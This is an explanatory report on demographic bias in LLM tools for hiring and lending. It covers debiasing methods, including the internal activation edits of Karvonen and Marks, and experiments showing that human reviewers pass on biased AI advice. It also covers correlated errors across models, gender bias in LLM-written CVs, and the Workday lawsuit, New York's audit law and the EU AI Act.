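Xian and colleagues developed a method for decisions when a person's group is unknown. To predict income, for example, they ask the LLM whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then ask which race the person probably is, once assuming that they earn more than that and once assuming that they don't. The LLM's probabilities for these answers give an estimate of how likely each combination of race and income is. A small conventional program learns from labelled past cases how to turn those estimates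 into decisions with smaller gaps between groups.

On five public datasets, adjusting the predictions in this way gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than leaving them unadjusted. The method worked with GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, because it needs only the probabilities of the possible answers. It was most useful when there were few labelled cases. On one census dataset, it beat a conventional model trained on the tabular data when there were fewer than about 1,000 labelled cases. With more data, its performance levelled off and the conventional model overtook it.

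The method doesn't clearly solve the legal problem. The bank never asks for an applicant's race, but its decision can depend on the model's guess at it, and a court might see little difference between using the guess and using the applicant's stated race. In most tests, leaving out the guess made the results worse. Xian and colleagues did not examine the law, and they tested the method only on benchmarks.

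### Editing the model's internal signals

Karvonen and Marks also tried removing information about race and gender inside the model. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers ran a model on invented texts about Black and White people and averaged the points for each group. The direction from one average to the other, called u, corresponds to race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

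When the model reads a new CV, the program moves every point along that direction to a neutral position, b, halfway between the two groups:

new signal = old signal − (position along u − b) × u

If signals for White names average 3 along this direction and signals for Black names average 1, the program sets every signal's value along it to 2. The rest of the signal stays the same, so the model can still use the candidate's experience and skills.

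The researchers tested this edit on four open models, using the same company-specific prompts in which instructions had failed. The gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also reduced the preference for candidates from historically Black colleges, although the texts used to find the direction had signalled race in other ways. This suggests that the edit removes some of the information about race that proxies carry, which redacting a name cannot do.

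| Model | General knowledge test, before | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss of general ability was small except in the smallest model. In prompts where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. Neither result measures whether an edited model still chooses the better candidate, so an employer should test that before using the model.

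The main restriction is that an organisation needs the model's weights and engineers who can alter its signals, so it cannot use the method on models it only rents. The edit also covers only the contrasts that the researchers defined, between Black and White people and between men and women. Karvonen and Marks note that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, on small models, cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompt template changed. The method suits only decisions in which race or gender should never matter, which excludes much of medicine.

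### Choosing measures for real use

Researchers have tested only instructions and internal editing on prompts with real CVs and company details, and only editing remained effective. Even those prompts lacked full job descriptions and covered a single occupation. The evidence for the fairness reward model and for Xian and colleagues' adjustment comes from benchmarks such as COMPAS.

A bank that rents a closed model therefore has fairly few options. It can remove names and other details that have no bearing on repayment, and it can instruct the model to be fair, without relying on that instruction. It can also compare the gaps between groups and the errors that different cut-offs would produce, then choose one cut-off for everyone. An employer that runs an open model can also edit the model's internals.

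Either organisation should test the complete prompt with altered copies of real files, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

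## From a model's advice to a real decision

In lending and hiring, an employee usually makes the final decision, and the tool only advises. Lawmakers treat this human role as a safeguard, but Narayanan complains that vendors use it as an excuse when their tools go wrong. In experiments, biased advice has generally led people to make biased decisions. When the advice was fair, people's own biases still affected the result.

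### How much a reviewer can correct

Suppose a bank's tool recommends loans for 60% of group a and 40% of group b, although the groups are equally creditworthy. Left alone, the bank's reviewers would approve 50% of each. If they follow the tool in 70% of cases, regardless of group, and use their own judgement in the rest, they will approve 57% of group a (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50) and 43% of group b. In general,

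final gap = w × tool's gap + (1 − w) × reviewers' own gap

where w is the share of cases in which the reviewers follow the tool. Here the gap falls from 20 points to 14, so these unbiased reviewers remove less than a third of the tool's bias. The formula also shows what happens when a fair tool advises biased reviewers. If their own gap is 10 points, 3 points of it remain.

Reviewers can do better than this only if they override the tool more often when it is wrong than when it is right. They can also do worse. For example, a fair tool might approve half of each group. If reviewers then overturn a tenth of its refusals in group A and a tenth of its approvals in group B, the approval rates become 55% for group A and 45% for group B.

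### Professionals who followed biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments on lending and hiring, with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first measured how hard 500 people worked at a laboratory task, as a stand-in for job performance, and how trustworthy they were in a game, for loan repayment.

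The researchers then trained two models on the data. They optimised one for accuracy, and it favoured men and Germans. They optimised the other for fairness by gender and nationality. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to, with advice from one of the models or with none.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. The discriminatory model's advice shifted their choices against women and Italians, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair model, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own preferences still affected whom they chose. The formula predicts both results if reviewers follow advice at about the same rate regardless of its quality.

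In later interviews, participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Many thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities such as interview performance. A reviewer who overrides a tool because of an impression from an interview may be correcting an error or adding a prejudice, and often can't tell which.

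EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human checks on AI suggestions are not enough to ensure fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the combined human-AI decisions, ask staff to justify overrides and give staff data on their own biases. The experiment did not test whether these measures work. It also used small models trained on laboratory data, so it provides only indirect evidence about LLMs.

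*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) is closer to LLM-based hiring. In the study, 528 people chose between candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from simulated AI systems whose racial preferences were based on estimates for real ones. With no advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. Some followed the advice even when they thought it was poor. People who first took a test of unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to pick a candidate who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

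The equal rates without advice mean that a reviewer who has passed a test for bias can still make biased decisions when using a tool. An organisation therefore has to test its staff and tool together.

#### Recommendations and flags

An older experiment suggests that the form of the advice also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), a study led from MIT, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to calls about men in a mental-health crisis by sending either medical help or the police. Without advice, their choices did not depend on the man's race or religion.

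Some participants then got advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased. When the model recommended an action, both clinicians and non-clinicians chose to call the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence.

The model was a version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than anything an organisation would use now, but the experiment was about how people respond to advice. A bank could apply the result by having the LLM list the facts relevant to repayment, such as the dates of the warehouse worker's hospital stay, without recommending whether to lend. The LLM would still choose which facts to list, so the bank would need to check whether that choice varies between groups.

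### Why hiding the group may not help

Removing race or sex from a tool's inputs can reduce disparities when the tool makes the decision. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that removing them can fail to reduce disparities when a biased person makes the decision with the tool's advice.

Suppose a reviewer must estimate the test scores of people in two groups. The groups are equally able, but the reviewer believes that group b scores 10 points lower. A tool estimates, without using group membership, that people with similar education average 70. The reviewer accepts 70 as the overall average but has no new information about the difference between the groups, so still assumes a 10-point gap and estimates 75 for group a and 65 for group b.

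A tool that uses group information would report an average for each group separately. The reviewer would see that both are about 70 and revise the belief. In the simplest version of the model by Gillis and colleagues, the expected gap that remains is

remaining gap = (σ² × δ + (n/2) × τ² × Δ) ÷ (σ² + (n/2) × τ²)

Here δ is the gap the reviewer believed in at the start and Δ is the true gap. The tool's averages come from n past cases, half from each group. σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, and τ measures how unsure the reviewer initially was about each group's average. With δ = 10, Δ = 0, σ = 20, τ = 10 and n = 40, the reviewer's estimate of the gap falls from 10 points to 1.7. If the reviewer is much more certain, with τ = 2, the estimate falls only to 8.3.

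Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with volunteers who estimated people's scores on a maths test. The volunteers saw each person's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. For some volunteers the average combined men and women, and for others it covered only people of the same gender. Those who saw combined averages gave men higher estimates on average, although women had scored higher. With separate averages, the estimated difference was indistinguishable from zero.

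These results were preliminary. The volunteers misjudged how education and age related to maths scores for each gender, but they do not seem to have rated women lower than men with the same profile. The experiment therefore shows that separate averages can correct a factual mistake, which is easier than correcting hostility.

A bank would have trouble using this remedy. If it showed loan officers separate repayment rates by race for each application, it would be using race in the decision, which raises the same legal problem as separate cut-offs. The method also depends on accurate records. If label bias makes one group's past results look worse than they were, a reviewer who relies on separate averages will repeat that error.

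### One model at many employers

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can try another, but that helps much less if both use the same screening model.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use copies of one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 30%.

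| What the ten employers use | Chance that all ten wrongly reject the same applicant |
|---|---|
| Ten independent screeners | 0.0006% |
| Five independent models, two employers each | 0.24% |
| Two independent models, five employers each | 9% |
| One model | 30% |

The total number of errors is the same in every row. Each employer's error rate is 30%, and a qualified applicant gets three wrongful rejections on average, so an auditor who examined the employers one at a time could not distinguish the rows. But independent screeners spread the rejections across nearly all qualified applicants, while a single model concentrates them on three in ten.

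Real screeners fall between these extremes. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants were rejected repeatedly more often than they would be if the decisions were independent. A shared LLM that learns from past hires could make this worse, because a stereotype it formed from a few early results would affect decisions at every employer using it.

#### Do different LLMs make different mistakes?

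Employers may not avoid the problem by choosing different LLMs, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

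Mistakes tended to be more similar between models from the same developer or with the same design. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. This suggests that better models will make fewer mistakes but will have more of the remaining ones in common. One plausible reason is overlap in the training text, since most developers draw on the same public web pages.

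Which applicants are suitable may differ between employers, whereas benchmark questions have a correct answer. Employers also write their own job descriptions and set their own cut-offs, which should make their decisions less alike. In the fourteen-model audit, the share of applicants that models advanced on the same task ranged from 13% to 91%, so different LLMs do not all screen applicants the same way. A proper test would give several current models the same CVs from people whose job performance is known, then count the good workers whom every model rejects.

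Employers can also reduce the problem by having people read a random sample of rejected applications. If each of the ten employers with the same model did this for 10% of its rejections, and the readers recognised every qualified applicant, a qualified applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten would fall from 30% to about 10% (0.3 × 0.9¹⁰). The employers would have to pay for the extra reading, and the readers would need to be less biased than the model.

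### When LLMs write the applications too

Applicants also use LLMs, often to write the CVs that employers' LLMs then assess. *Automating inequality?*, a November 2026 PNAS paper by researchers at Bocconi University, tests both steps for gender bias.

Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 CVs, 60 per model for each of 98 US occupations. The researchers changed only the applicant's gender in the request, then had LLMs score the candidates and suggest a salary.

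The CVs for women more often emphasised friendliness, helpfulness and willingness to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time.

#### A bias that averages out

Women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Across all 98 occupations, there was almost no difference.

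The researchers also simulated the first round of screening. In the occupations with the fewest women, female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely than male candidates to get through. With that gap, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's falls below the four-fifths threshold whenever fewer than 24% of men pass.

Both steps contributed to the difference. The models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender, and their scores also changed with the wording that an LLM had chosen for each gender. The pattern resembles the occupational stereotypes in stories written by post-trained models.

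Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that these opposite effects explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. They could explain some of the contradictions. If women score 2.7% lower in some jobs and 2.7% higher in others, an audit with three-quarters of its jobs in the first group will show an average disadvantage of 1.35% for women, and one with the opposite mix will show an advantage. But the mix of jobs does not readily explain the conflicting findings on race, or results that change with the form of the question.

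#### Suggested pay

When the prompt gave the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less pay for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. Carrasco Farré points out that the average difference is far smaller than the real pay gap. The difference could still affect an applicant who asks an LLM what salary to request, and an audit of the employer's tool would not reveal it.

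The result also depended on whether the applicant's gender was stated explicitly or signalled by a name. With names, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 tended to suggest higher pay for women than for men.

#### What reduced the bias

Giving the models detailed information about an applicant's education and experience made the CVs for men and women more alike, but did not remove the bias in scoring. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed little. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% in every type of occupation, several times the size of the original bias.

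The team planned the work well before these models existed. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered the experiment in May 2024 and listed gender differences in the CVs and in screening rates as the main outcomes. Registering outcomes in advance makes it harder for researchers to pick out striking results afterwards, but suggested pay was not among the outcomes listed.

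Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the experiments were in English, used the US labour market as their reference and did not follow any real hiring. The baseline CVs also came from brief requests, so a real applicant who supplies a full work history and edits the draft should get a less stereotyped CV.

Replacing the LLM screener with a person might not help a woman who used an LLM to write her CV. Pringle (2026), in *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman*, describes an experiment in which people judged the same AI-generated CV under a man's or a woman's name. The CV got a 97% approval rating under the man's name, and reviewers were more likely to call it "weak" under the woman's name.

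#### Preferring their own prose

LLM screeners can also favour applicants who use the same LLM as the employer. In a large experiment with CVs, models consistently preferred versions they had written to versions by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's LLM were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. For example, if 20% of applicants who wrote their own CVs reached the shortlist, about 25% to 32% of those who used the employer's LLM would.

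This preference can produce a gap between groups that use LLMs at different rates, even though it has nothing to do with race or sex. Suppose a screener shortlists 30% of applicants who used the same LLM it runs on and 20% of everyone else. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B used that LLM, the screener will shortlist 26% of group A and 23% of group B, and an audit that only swapped names would not detect this gap.

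The effect could also help applicants whose dialect or second-language English would count against them, if they have an LLM rewrite their applications. Employers could try simple measures that interfere with a model's ability to recognise its own text, which cut the preference by more than half in many cases. They could also test the screener on pairs of CVs that contain the same facts, one written by a person and the other by an LLM.

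### What the law requires

#### The Workday case

In the leading US case, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

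In June 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). They include claims under California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

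The ruling lets the claims proceed but does not establish that Workday discriminated. It means other vendors of screening software may also have to defend their products in court, even though their customers do the hiring. Gao and colleagues describe the case as the first federal class action to challenge such tools under existing discrimination law.

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose data that no outside auditor could get, but this one has been slow to do so. Bot Mutiny reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them, and that the plaintiffs have obtained no applicant data from its customers. In 2025, Workday told the court that it could identify an applicant's score if the customer agreed. Until the plaintiffs have the scores, they can't compare how the software scored older and younger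 applicants.

#### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. It does not have to cover age or disability, so it could miss two of the three kinds of discrimination that Mobley alleges.

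Compliance has also been hard to verify, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law or may have no tool the law covers, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

Even a proper audit can miss a problem if it combines results from different jobs, as the averages in the PNAS study do. Earlier audits of pymetrics missed significant racial disparities for this reason, according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026). If the tool had recommended Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group for each position, about 29,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

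The city could fix this by requiring results for each occupation, though small samples would make many of them uncertain. It could also require evidence that a tool predicts job performance. Because the audit covers the tool's output, it does not show what recruiters do with the advice.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more of the process. It classes AI systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Gaudeul and colleagues explain that Article 10 requires providers of such systems to examine their datasets for bias and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce it. Article 14 requires effective human oversight.

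The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending.

The duty to examine data suits a scorecard because its maker can check the whole table of past customers. A company that builds a lending tool on somebody else's LLM usually can't obtain the pre-training text, and couldn't reliably predict the tool's decisions from it anyway. Testing the finished tool on loan files would give better evidence of how it decides.

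An employer could meet the oversight duty by appointing a trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the tool, but the experiments suggest that the recruiter would still pass on much of its bias. To check whether oversight works, a regulator should ask for both the tool's recommendations and the final decisions, broken down by group. If the gaps between groups are nearly the same in both, the reviewer is correcting very little.

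Neither the New York law nor the AI Act requires anyone to count the applicants whom every employer rejects. Counting them takes records of the same person's applications to different employers, which Bommasani and colleagues had only because one vendor agreed to share its data.
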